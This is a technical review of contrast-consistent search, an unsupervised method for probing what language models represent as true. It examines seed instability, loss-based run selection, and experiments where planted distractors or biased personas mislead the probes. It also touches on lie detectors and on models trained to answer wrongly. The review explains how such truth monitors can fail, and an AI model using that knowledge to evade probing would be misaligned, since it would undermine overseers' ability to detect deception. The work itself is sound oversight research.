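In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to identify what a language model represents as true without relying on its output or on human labels. They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They used 1,000 examples from most datasets, 60% for training and 40% for testing.

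CCS needs pairs of opposite answers, called contrast pairs, which can be made for many tasks. For a film review, one text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Burns and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each text.

Normalization subtracts the average yes activation from the yes texts and the average no activation from the no texts. It works best when yes is the right answer half the time. Suppose that, along some direction, a true text lies at +1 and a false one at −1, and that yes is correct for a share q of the questions. The yes texts then average 2q − 1, so after subtraction the true ones lie at 2 − 2q and the false ones at −2q. With q = 0.5, these values are 1 and −1. With q = 0.9, they are 0.2 and −1.8, and a little noise can push a true text to the wrong side of zero. With q = 1, the truth signal disappears. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance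 of Contrast-Consistent Search* raises this objection and notes that Burns and colleagues had used the labels to balance their datasets. On film reviews, accuracy fell considerably once the balance reached 20 to 80.

The linear probe is p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. Training starts from a random θ of length 1 and makes 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss.

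The probe answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and comparing the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means yes, so the reported accuracy is the higher of the two test-set scores obtained by trying each side as yes. This accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

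In models with both an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer, Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose which part to probe. They took the part that generally gave the lower loss. For a model called UnifiedQA this was the encoder, which was also slightly more accurate (82.1% against 81.0%). *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) found the decoder more accurate in a smaller version of UnifiedQA. Over five datasets, the encoder probes averaged 69% and the decoder probes 83%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the encoder probe was 52% accurate and the decoder probe 98%, although the encoder probe gave more confident outputs. Confident outputs lower one term of the loss, but Fry and colleagues do not report the total loss, so choosing by loss might have picked either part.

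The accuracy of CCS also depends on which layer it probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports its best accuracy over all layers, which gives CCS an advantage because picking the best layer requires labels. CCS still reached only 53% to 67% on three benchmarks, while a newer unsupervised method reached 68% to 91%.

Burns and colleagues reported only the selected run, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the nine discarded runs were better or worse. Farquhar and colleagues therefore reported all 50 of their seeds.

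### Untrained probes and principal components

A 50% baseline is too low for CCS. In a 2023 replication with ten seeds per experiment, untrained random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Little of this comes from choosing the better of the two labellings, which raises the expected accuracy of pure guesses on 400 test questions only from 50% to about 52%. The rest must come from the activations. A CCS probe classifies a question by which side of a plane the difference x⁺ − x⁻ falls on. If the differences form two opposite clusters, even a randomly tilted plane will often separate many of them.

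Burns replied that the success of random directions was further evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. He also noted that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' results support that doubt. Their random probes reached about 81% on film and product reviews with DeBERTa, but averaged only 56% with GPT-Neo. Across all models and datasets, random probes averaged 64% and CCS averaged 71%.

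A second baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences x⁺ − x⁻, PCA reached 70.1% accuracy in Burns and colleagues' own comparison, only 1.1 points below CCS, without random starts or a special loss. This suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs. Fry and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after finding that several other losses did about as well as CCS.

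The agreement between PCA and CCS is partly built in, however. The research group EleutherAI explains why with a standard identity. If A and B are the scores of the yes and no texts along some direction, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The two variances are large when scores are far from the middle, much as the CCS confidence term requires. The last part is large when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other, which resembles consistency. PCA and CCS therefore optimize similar quantities, so their agreement on a direction is weak evidence that the direction is truth.

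PCA can also fail badly where CCS succeeds. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested both methods on statements about which country a city is in, using the activations at the full stop after the answer. PCA's top component was only 51% accurate, while CCS reached 98%. PCA's second component was 97% accurate, so the activations did encode truth, but something else varied more.

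### Twenty probes that share no direction

The 2023 replication also tested whether CCS had found the only good probe. The experimenter trained a series of probes, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to those of all earlier probes. With UnifiedQA and all datasets combined, accuracy barely fell over 20 rounds. Ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%.

Burns agreed that CCS had not found a unique direction but questioned whether the 20 probes represented different features. Many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a thousand-dimensional space. If the probes give the same answers, it hardly matters which one the lowest-loss rule selects.

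One follow-up experiment seemed to support this view, but it can't show whether there was one feature or several. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activation, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. A reader of the replication showed that the same operation also makes linear classifiers fail on artificial data with two separate informative features. Comparing the probes' answers on questions where truth and the likely alternative features would give different answers would be more informative than comparing their directions.

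The same replication raised doubts about the loss itself. A probe that outputs the same number p for every text has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p², which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. On questions outside the training set, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this constant guess, yet many of their answers were still correct. For example, a probe that outputs 0.95 for the yes text and 0.90 for the no text rates both contradictory texts as very likely true, and its loss is about 1.53. To answer, it averages the yes output with one minus the no output, which gives (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525. This is above 0.5, so it still answers yes.

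Overfitting is a likely reason. Training on 600 questions in a single wording gives the probe 1,200 activations to fit. Each activation in the model GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can generally fit almost any pattern of yes and no answers with very little training loss. Restricting the probe to be linear then does little to keep it from fitting arbitrary features. Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine wordings of each question, which leaves the probe less freedom to overfit.

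Burns did not consider the gap between training and test loss very important, because CCS needs no labels, so a user can add any question of interest to the training data, and because accuracy is what matters in the end. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort statements into two groups. It does not support the ten-run rule, because a probe that stays accurate while its loss is worse than a constant's is evidence that loss does not always track accuracy.

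### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem ran the most systematic seed sweep of CCS on ordinary data. For each of nine datasets, they trained 30 probes on activations from a middle layer of Meta's language model Llama-2-7b at the answer itself, and another 30 at the full stop after it. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the seeds, in per cent.

| Dataset | At the answer | At the full stop |
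|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (does a conclusion follow?) | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
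| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

The seed hardly matters on the first four datasets, so restarts would waste computation there. On EntailmentBank and SNLI, the seed can determine whether the probe is useful. At the full stop on EntailmentBank, the median run was 93% accurate and the worst 48%. At the answer on SNLI, the median was 86% and the worst 49%.

Some of these figures are inconsistent, though the contrast between stable and unstable datasets is still clear. For EntailmentBank at the answer, Schouten and Bloem report a mean accuracy of 79% but a lowest accuracy of 84%, which can't both be true of the same 30 runs. Their range for film reviews at the full stop, 87% to 89%, is also too narrow for a standard deviation of 7.

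The lowest-loss rule would help on the unstable datasets if the bad runs have higher losses than the good ones, but not if they have lower losses. Schouten and Bloem don't report the loss of each run, and we can't tell which is the case from the accuracies alone.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't mean that the probes are right. On COPA at the full stop, the 30 runs were consistently close to chance. Fry and colleagues found a more striking example when they measured the cosine similarity of probes, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for random ones. On RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, 20 CCS probes had an average similarity of 0.97, but CCS was only 52% accurate. A supervised probe reached 70% on the same activations, so they contained some information about the right answers. Someone without labels would see nearly identical results from every seed and might well conclude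 that the probes were right.

### How the loss favours prominent features

Schouten and Bloem suspected that the two-part loss was causing the instability, so they trained probes with each part alone on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. The confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, close to those of full CCS. The consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%.

This was unexpected, because the confidence term was only meant to stop a probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem prevented that in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training data do not vary, but the consistency term alone still reached only 58% to 77%.

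Their explanation is that the confidence term steers training towards prominent features, because a probe can use these to give confident outputs with smaller weights. They checked this on the film reviews. Probes trained with only the consistency term had almost no component along the directions of greatest variation. Adding the confidence term increased that component, and probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the most variable direction.

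The table shows how strong the effect can be, calculated for probes with a θ of length 1 and no constant term. Each row is a feature that gives the two texts of every pair the projections shown.

| θ·x for the two texts | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 and −2 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

The first two features are perfectly consistent. In the first row, the less likely text gets a probability of σ(−1) = 0.269, whose square is 0.072. In the second, it gets σ(−3) = 0.047, whose square is 0.002. The more prominent feature has the lower loss regardless of what it represents. If the first feature is truth and the second is whether a review mentions a price, the lowest-loss rule selects the price probe. The third feature also has a lower loss than the first, although it isn't fully consistent.

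The calculation depends on the probes having equal length. Tripling θ in the first row gives projections of 3 and −3 and the same loss as in the second, so a prominent feature's advantage would disappear with unlimited training. In practice, a prominent feature has an advantage because training starts at length 1 and stops after a fixed number of steps, and the optimizer that Burns and colleagues used also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

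A direction's prominence in the activations is also a questionable guide to whether a language model uses it. Burns and colleagues note that one could stretch the activations along some direction, making it more prominent, and rescale the next layer to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. CCS works as often as it does because the two texts of a contrast pair are almost identical apart from their truth, so truth tends to be one of the most prominent differences between them.

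Favouring prominent features can even help. Fry and colleagues built a simpler loss with an adjustable balance between a large gap within each pair and consistency. It matched CCS best with at least 90% of the weight on consistency. On BoolQ with the UnifiedQA encoder, that setting gave 52% accuracy, about the same as CCS, while putting all the weight on the gap gave 78%. CCS's stronger emphasis on consistency had made it miss a prominent direction that matched the true answers more closely.

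### A version without seeds

What CCS ought to look for, Schouten and Bloem argue, is relative consistency. The projections of the two texts should cancel out, and they should do so along a direction in which the activations vary enough for the cancellation to mean something. For a direction θ of length 1, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the projections of the two texts in pair i. One version of their method minimizes

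Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2 Σ aᵢbᵢ

This is smallest when aᵢ and bᵢ are large and have opposite signs. Finding the best θ is an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra calculation that gives the exact optimum, so there are no seeds or runs to choose from. Another version divides the first sum by the second instead of subtracting it.

For the three rows of the table above, the difference version gives −2, −18 and −12 per pair, so it still ranks the price feature first and the slightly inconsistent feature ahead of truth. The ratio version gives 0, 0 and 0.08, which ties truth with the price feature and puts the inconsistent feature last. Dividing removes the advantage of prominence, but it also lets a faint direction score as well as a strong one.

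The two versions usually performed similarly. They nearly matched CCS where it gave the same accuracy with every seed, and generally fell between its worst and best runs where it was unstable. On SNLI at the answer, for instance, they reached 82% and 73%, while CCS ranged from 49% to 90%. Both versions give a repeatable result, but not necessarily the best one available.

The calculation also returns a set of directions at right angles to each other, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. If the pairs differ in just one respect, the first eigenvalue should stand out, as it did for the Amazon reviews. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and for SNLI they declined gradually. Schouten and Bloem found no single dominant eigenvalue on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, which suggests that its runs vary because the pairs differ in several respects.

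The task in COPA is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, given that a host served dinner to his guests, the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. The top direction for COPA gave high scores to unpleasant outcomes and low scores to pleasant ones, so it was tracking sentiment. As a truth probe, it was 53% accurate. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, which was 68% accurate.

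In this example, the exact optimum of an unsupervised objective is spurious, and the second-best direction is closer to what the user wants. More computation would not help, because the exact optimum is already known. The example does not prove that CCS's own loss ranks the two features in the same order, and recognizing the second direction as the better one required labels.

EleutherAI had tried a similar remedy in a project that began in spring 2023, after finding that CCS could vary widely from run to run. Its method also has an exact solution, which makes the results repeatable, and it requires paraphrases of a statement to get similar scores. The team tested the method on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful, because no setting clearly generalized better than simpler probes.

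### When a good score is not enough

An accurate run can also be spurious. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained CCS 100 times on Gemma 3, a language model from Google. In 70 runs, the probe classified at least 90% of held-out factual questions correctly. The researchers retested those 70 probes after long role-play conversations in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. Many then did worse than chance, even on basic factual questions unrelated to the conversation. Supervised probes largely kept their accuracy on such questions, so the model still represented the answers in a form a probe could read. Many of the 70 CCS probes had probably found something that coincides with truth only in short prompts.

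Choosing the lowest-loss run is more reliable when the loss is measured against labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training each probe with 100 seeds and keeping the one with the lowest loss on separate validation data. This lowered the test loss by only 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, while changing the probe's design lowered it by up to 0.039.

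Seed sweeps on ordinary datasets can therefore show that CCS is unstable or that several different probes score well, but they rarely show what an inaccurate probe is tracking. A run that scores 49% on SNLI may be tracking sentiment, sentence length or nothing in particular, and its accuracy would be about the same in each case. Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction in COPA only by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, which worked because sentiment is easy for a person to notice.

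## Experiments with planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues planted distractors, or misleading features, in the texts that CCS learns from and checked which feature each probe had found. Because they had planted the distractors themselves, they knew what to look for when a probe missed the truth.

### Two accuracies for every probe

The experimenter adds one version of the distractor to a random half of the questions and another version to the rest, regardless of the right answers. They then measure the probe's accuracy twice, once against the truth and once against the distractor.

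If the truth and the distractor are independent and evenly balanced, they agree on half of the questions. On the other half, any yes/no answer matches exactly one of them, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 150%. A probe that follows the distractor perfectly must therefore score 50% on the truth. A probe that follows neither may also score 50% on the truth, so the two cases can only be distinguished by measuring accuracy on the distractor.

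Farquhar and colleagues used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The tasks used film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and texts to be classified by topic. The researchers ran 50 seeds per method. Besides CCS, they applied PCA and k-means to the differences between paired activations. Untrained probes served as a lower baseline and a probe trained on labels as an upper baseline.

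### "Banana" and "Shed"

In the simplest experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same irrelevant word. For half the film reviews, one text ends in "positive. Banana" and the other in "negative. Banana". For the other half, the word is "Shed".

With ordinary prompts, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations, but adding the words lowered their accuracy on sentiment to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. A substantial number of CCS runs also separated the two words, with 100% accuracy, while others did not, although the runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

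On the topic task, PCA and k-means still found the right topics, while CCS found the topic with some seeds and the irrelevant word with others. Chinchilla's activations varied most along a direction that matched the right answer, and second most along one that matched the irrelevant word.

T5-11B gave similar results to Chinchilla on the reviews and passages, but with lower accuracy. On the topic task, all its unsupervised probes were close to chance, even though the probe trained on labels solved it. The distractor affected the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL less, but some CCS seeds still produced probes that detected it.

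The word's position probably makes this test unusually hard. Farquhar and colleagues put Banana or Shed at the end of each text, where they also read the activations. The same word earlier in the prompt might be less prominent.

### How the distractor survives normalization

CCS seems at first unable to learn this distractor. A probe that outputs 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed gives both texts of a pair the same probability, so the consistency term is 1 for every pair. A reader raised this objection when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discussed their results online.

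The probe responds to a combination of the word and the label. It outputs 1 for "positive" with Banana and for "negative" with Shed, and 0 for the other two combinations. Its outputs for each pair add up to 1 and the loss is zero, but its answer depends only on the word.

Such a combination can remain after normalization. For example, suppose the positive and negative texts are further apart along some direction when they end in Banana than when they end in Shed.

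| Text ends in | Original position | After subtracting the average for each label | After also treating each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ordinary normalization subtracts the average of all positive texts, which is 1, and the average of all negative texts, which is −1. The two texts in each pair then have exactly opposite values, and the word determines which value is positive. The feature therefore meets CCS's consistency condition perfectly.

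Farquhar and colleagues had seen this structure in plots that they did not publish, and they called its generality speculation.

### Alice's opinions

The second experiment replaces the irrelevant words with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then states, at random, that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative.

With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review, and this time the CCS runs did not split. Mentioning the opinion once was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, so Farquhar and colleagues mentioned it five times in that model's main test, but its CCS runs still split.

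It is less clear that these probes detect what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, which would give the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that Alice's opinion can distract CCS, but not that CCS found a representation of a simulated person's beliefs.

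The third experiment removes that giveaway. The task is to choose which of two topics fits a text, and half of the texts are about companies. Worked examples in the prompt show Alice answering correctly except when the text is about a company, where she deliberately gives the wrong topic because she dislikes capitalism. The model must work out Alice's answer to the final question.

A probe that follows the truth should score close to 100% on companies, and one that follows Alice should score close to 0%. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which side of the probe means yes, because choosing whichever labelling scored better on companies would have hidden the reversal.

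Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both, as did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL. On T5-11B, whether or not Alice was biased, CCS did much better on companies than on other topics, where it was about 60% accurate. Farquhar and colleagues think those probes had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company.

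### Which seeds have the lower loss?

Farquhar and colleagues report the accuracy of every seed but not the losses. No published study appears to report losses for the two groups of seeds, so any link between the lowest loss and the distractor is an inference.

The missing losses matter a lot. Suppose that 45% of runs follow Alice and the rest follow the truth, roughly as in the third experiment, and that a user keeps the lowest-loss run out of ten.

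| How the losses compare | Chance that the selected run follows Alice |
|---|---|
| Every run that follows Alice has a lower loss | 99.7% |
| Loss is unrelated to which feature a run found | 45% |
| Every faithful run has a lower loss | 0.03% |

The same set of accuracies is compatible with all three rows.

CCS tends to give prominent features a lower loss. Prominent features should have had this advantage in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, because the probes started at a length of about 1 and training stopped after 1,000 passes. The advantage was perhaps smaller than in the original method, because they turned off weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

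For Banana and Shed on film reviews, this suggests that the lowest-loss run would separate the two words. However, sentiment accuracy was at chance, so there were few if any faithful runs for the rule to discard. No way of choosing among runs would have helped with Alice's stated opinion on Chinchilla either, because nearly all of them followed Alice.

The topic task with irrelevant words and the experiment with Alice's implied opinion each produced both faithful and distracted runs. PCA and k-means found the right answers in both experiments, which suggests that truth was the more prominent feature. If so, the faithful runs probably had lower loss, and choosing the lowest-loss run would have helped.

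These experiments show that training from ordinary random starts does reach distractors, which the theorems about CCS could not show. They contain no confirmed case of the lowest-loss rule choosing a distracted probe over a faithful one. Recording each run's final loss beside its two accuracies would show whether this happened, with almost no extra work.

### Normalizing within clusters

The last column of the Banana and Shed table suggests normalizing the Banana texts and the Shed texts separately as a remedy. A user who doesn't know what the distractor is can't do this by hand. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) uses a clustering algorithm to find the groups.

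The algorithm first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. This should cancel whatever distinguishes a true text from a false one, while keeping what the two texts share, such as an added word. The algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages and normalizes each group separately. CCS or PCA runs on the result as usual.

The table gives percentage accuracy on sentiment for film reviews and the language model Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes in each setting.

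| Method | Random words, ordinary | Random words, by cluster | Alice's stated opinion, ordinary | Alice's stated opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Probe trained on labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

With Alice's opinion in the prompt, clustering closed about 70% of the gap between CCS and the probe trained on labels, but it did almost nothing for PCA. On Phi-2, one of five other language models, probes did worse with clustering than without it.

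The distractions were also weaker than those Farquhar and colleagues had found. When Alice's opinion was stated, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B scored about 50% on sentiment, but only a few predicted her opinion instead. On the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than it had on Chinchilla.

Laurito and colleagues tested three models and could not reproduce the result with Alice's implied opinion on any of them. On Mistral-7B, no probe came close to giving Alice's wrong answers about companies, and PCA was right every time. They suspect model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla is ten times larger and may represent Alice's bias more clearly.

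The models' outputs complicate this explanation. When Laurito and colleagues let the models complete the prompt, the bias lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. The prompt asks what Alice says, so a wrong topic is a reasonable completion. These smaller models had evidently picked up much of Alice's habit, but CCS didn't find it because it wasn't prominent enough in the activations the probes read.

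### Maths, politics and online comments

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods and distractors. They took maths word problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, and asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B whether the first solution was more correct than the second. They then added one of three distractors, always at random:

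- a remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions
- extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution
- a change of one solution into the past or future tense

The methods included CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting the model without labels. They also included a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would also work on the maths problems.

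The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the added punctuation, and within 2 with the changed tense. A random feature therefore has to be prominent to the model to disrupt these methods, and a professor's opinion seems to be much more prominent than a verb tense.

Normalizing within clusters did not noticeably help CCS or PCA against the professor, possibly because the professor gives a different number for every problem, whereas Banana and Shed divide the texts into two obvious groups.

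For the other two tests, Canavan and colleagues did not need to add anything to the texts. One used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. The other used comments from news sites, which can be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. In both tests, they specified in the prompt which property to judge.

| Property the prompt asked for | Competing property | What the methods tracked | Exception |
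|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Factual accuracy | Political leaning | None |
| Factual accuracy | Political leaning | Mostly political leaning | Combinations of many PCA probes |
| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | Toxicity about as much or more | Prompting with the model's own earlier answers as examples |

Farquhar and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2023, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They found mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy and could not rule out a bug or a model too weak to detect the pattern. The 2026 results are much clearer evidence that a probe can track political leaning instead of factual accuracy.

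These results are also evidence about methods other than CCS. PCA has no random restarts that affect its optimum, and the prompting methods don't minimize a loss over probe weights, yet nearly all of these methods followed political leaning. A different rule for choosing among CCS runs might avoid some failures, but it wouldn't help here because these methods don't produce multiple runs to choose from.

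Canavan and colleagues also gave the probes two advantages that a user without labels would not have. They used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems, and they used labels to decide which side of the unsupervised probes meant true.

### Skewed training sets

A person screening commands for rare attacks will have far more safe examples than malicious ones. Normalization should then remove much of the truth signal, as in the earlier example where "yes" was nearly always correct. Canavan and colleagues tested this by changing the share of correct solutions in the maths training set.

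When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well or better. This is surprising because subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal in both cases. Perhaps the model recognizes some mistakes more clearly than others, so part of the signal varies between problems and survives the subtraction, but Canavan and colleagues did not test this.

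They also tried the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a malicious program. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen example of one class above a randomly chosen example of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Language model | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Llama 3.1 8B | Half safe | About 0.75 |
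| All methods except the easy-task probe | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 99% or 100% safe | At most 0.75 |
| Easy-task probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Labelled number comparisons | 0.67 |
| Easy-task probe | Llama 3.1 70B | Labelled number comparisons | 0.87 |

The easy-task probe never sees the commands during training, so their imbalance can't affect it. Its success depended heavily on the language model, however.

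The unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, attributes this partly to prominent features such as answer length.

The commands also contain a confounder that could have the opposite effect. A weaker language model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A probe that detected the weaker model's style could therefore appear partly successful at detecting attacks. Planting a distractor at random avoids this problem because the distractor is unrelated to the truth and so can't raise a probe's measured accuracy.

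### How artificial are the tests?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that inserting "Banana" and "Shed" was heavy-handed. They answer the objection that nobody would put such words into real data by arguing that users may overlook subtler patterns, such as a set of questions that happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

The political statements and news comments are better evidence against the objection, since people wrote them for ordinary purposes. But the researchers still chose which properties to compare, so we can't tell from the results how often an unknown feature outranks the truth in a typical dataset. Some of the 2026 tests were also unrealistic. One mixed maths solutions with political opinions, and the CCS probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of text. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was unnaturally large.

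A defender of CCS could also reply that a better prompt would make the truth more prominent, and there is some evidence for this. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about common misconceptions improved when the prompt told Chinchilla to read them literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues tried similar instructions with Mistral-7B on a set of true and false claims. Addressing the instructions to a professor raised accuracy from 66% to 76% for CCS and from 66% to 79% for PCA. A probe trained on labels scored 81% with or without the instructions, so the information was already present and the prompt made it easier to find without labels.

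But someone without labels has no reliable way to tell which prompt is better, and even a clear prompt is not always enough. When the prompt asked whether each of the political statements was factually correct, most methods still sorted them by political leaning.

Training a model to follow instructions may offer more protection. T5-FLAN-XXL was harder to distract than T5-11B, both with irrelevant words and with Alice's stated opinion, although repeating the opinion often enough still distracted it. This compares only one pair of models, and both are old. Canavan and colleagues deliberately assumed a model without such training, so their results don't show how easily distractors would mislead probes on a modern assistant.

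Another response is to change what the probe compares. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. For each question, the method subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions. An irrelevant property shared by every option of a question largely cancels out, and an endorsement placed on options at random should cancel on average, but a property that right options tend to share, such as greater length, would remain. The method gives one direction without random restarts, but it requires the right answers to the initial questions, and CCS was designed to work without such labels.

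## Seed sweeps of unsupervised representations

The CCS studies report each seed's accuracy but not its loss. Locatello and colleagues compared quality with several loss-like scores across thousands of models trained to learn disentangled representations of images. Their impossibility theorem left open whether training might find disentangled solutions in practice, and whether a user could recognise them.

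### Pictures with known factors

Researchers use synthetic pictures to test whether each learned variable tracks a single factor, such as position or colour, because nobody has a full list of the factors behind a photograph. The dSprites dataset, for instance, contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, or 737,280 pictures. A method trains on the pictures alone, and researchers then use the known factors to check what each variable tracks.

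The methods in the study are all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network compresses a picture into a few numbers, ten in this study, and a decoder network tries to redraw the picture from them. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw. The basic loss is

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

The KL term measures how far the encoder's output for each picture is from a standard normal distribution. With β = 1, the loss is the negative of the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-likelihood. The six methods change the weight of the KL term or add other penalties, mostly to make the learned variables independent of one another.

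Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 seeds per combination. This produced 12,600 models, which would take about two and a half years to reproduce on a single graphics processor. They scored every model with six disentanglement metrics. One of these, the mutual information gap, takes the two variables that carry the most information about a factor and measures the difference in how much they carry. A large gap means that a single variable carries most of the information about that factor.

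### How much depends on the seed

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. The standard deviation between seeds at a fixed setting was therefore about 64% of the standard deviation across all models on a dataset. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength beat a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

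Someone who trains a single model therefore leaves much of its quality to chance, and the loss does not reliably show which runs turned out well. Locatello and colleagues tested four scores that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and total correlation, which measures how far a set of variables is from being independent. They computed the rank correlation of each score with each disentanglement metric. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing models by these scores was unlikely to work.

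One reason may be that several methods penalise dependence between the random draws that the decoder receives, whereas researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation. A stronger penalty generally reduced the total correlation of the draws, as intended, but generally increased that of the means. The one exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

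### Uninformative or misleading?

A loss that does not predict quality is a different problem from a loss that is lowest for the worst run. The table shows the difference in a simple case where loss and quality are jointly normal. It gives the expected quality of the lowest-loss run, in standard deviations above or below an average run.

| Correlation between low loss and high quality | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
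|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| 0.2 | +0.31 | +0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.12 |

With no correlation, the lowest-loss run is on average as good as a run picked at random, so the other 49 runs only waste computation. Restarts make the result worse only when the correlation is negative.

Locatello and colleagues' data support the claim that these scores do not reliably indicate quality, but do not establish that the lowest-loss run tends to be the worst. An inconsistent pattern could also mean that choosing the lowest-loss run helps on one dataset and hurts on another.

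The study is also not an exact test of the lowest-loss rule, which compares runs that share a loss function and differ only in their seed. Locatello and colleagues report the correlations by dataset, apparently pooling methods, penalty strengths and seeds. The correlation could be weak overall but stronger among the 50 seeds of a single setting.

### Borrowing settings from another dataset

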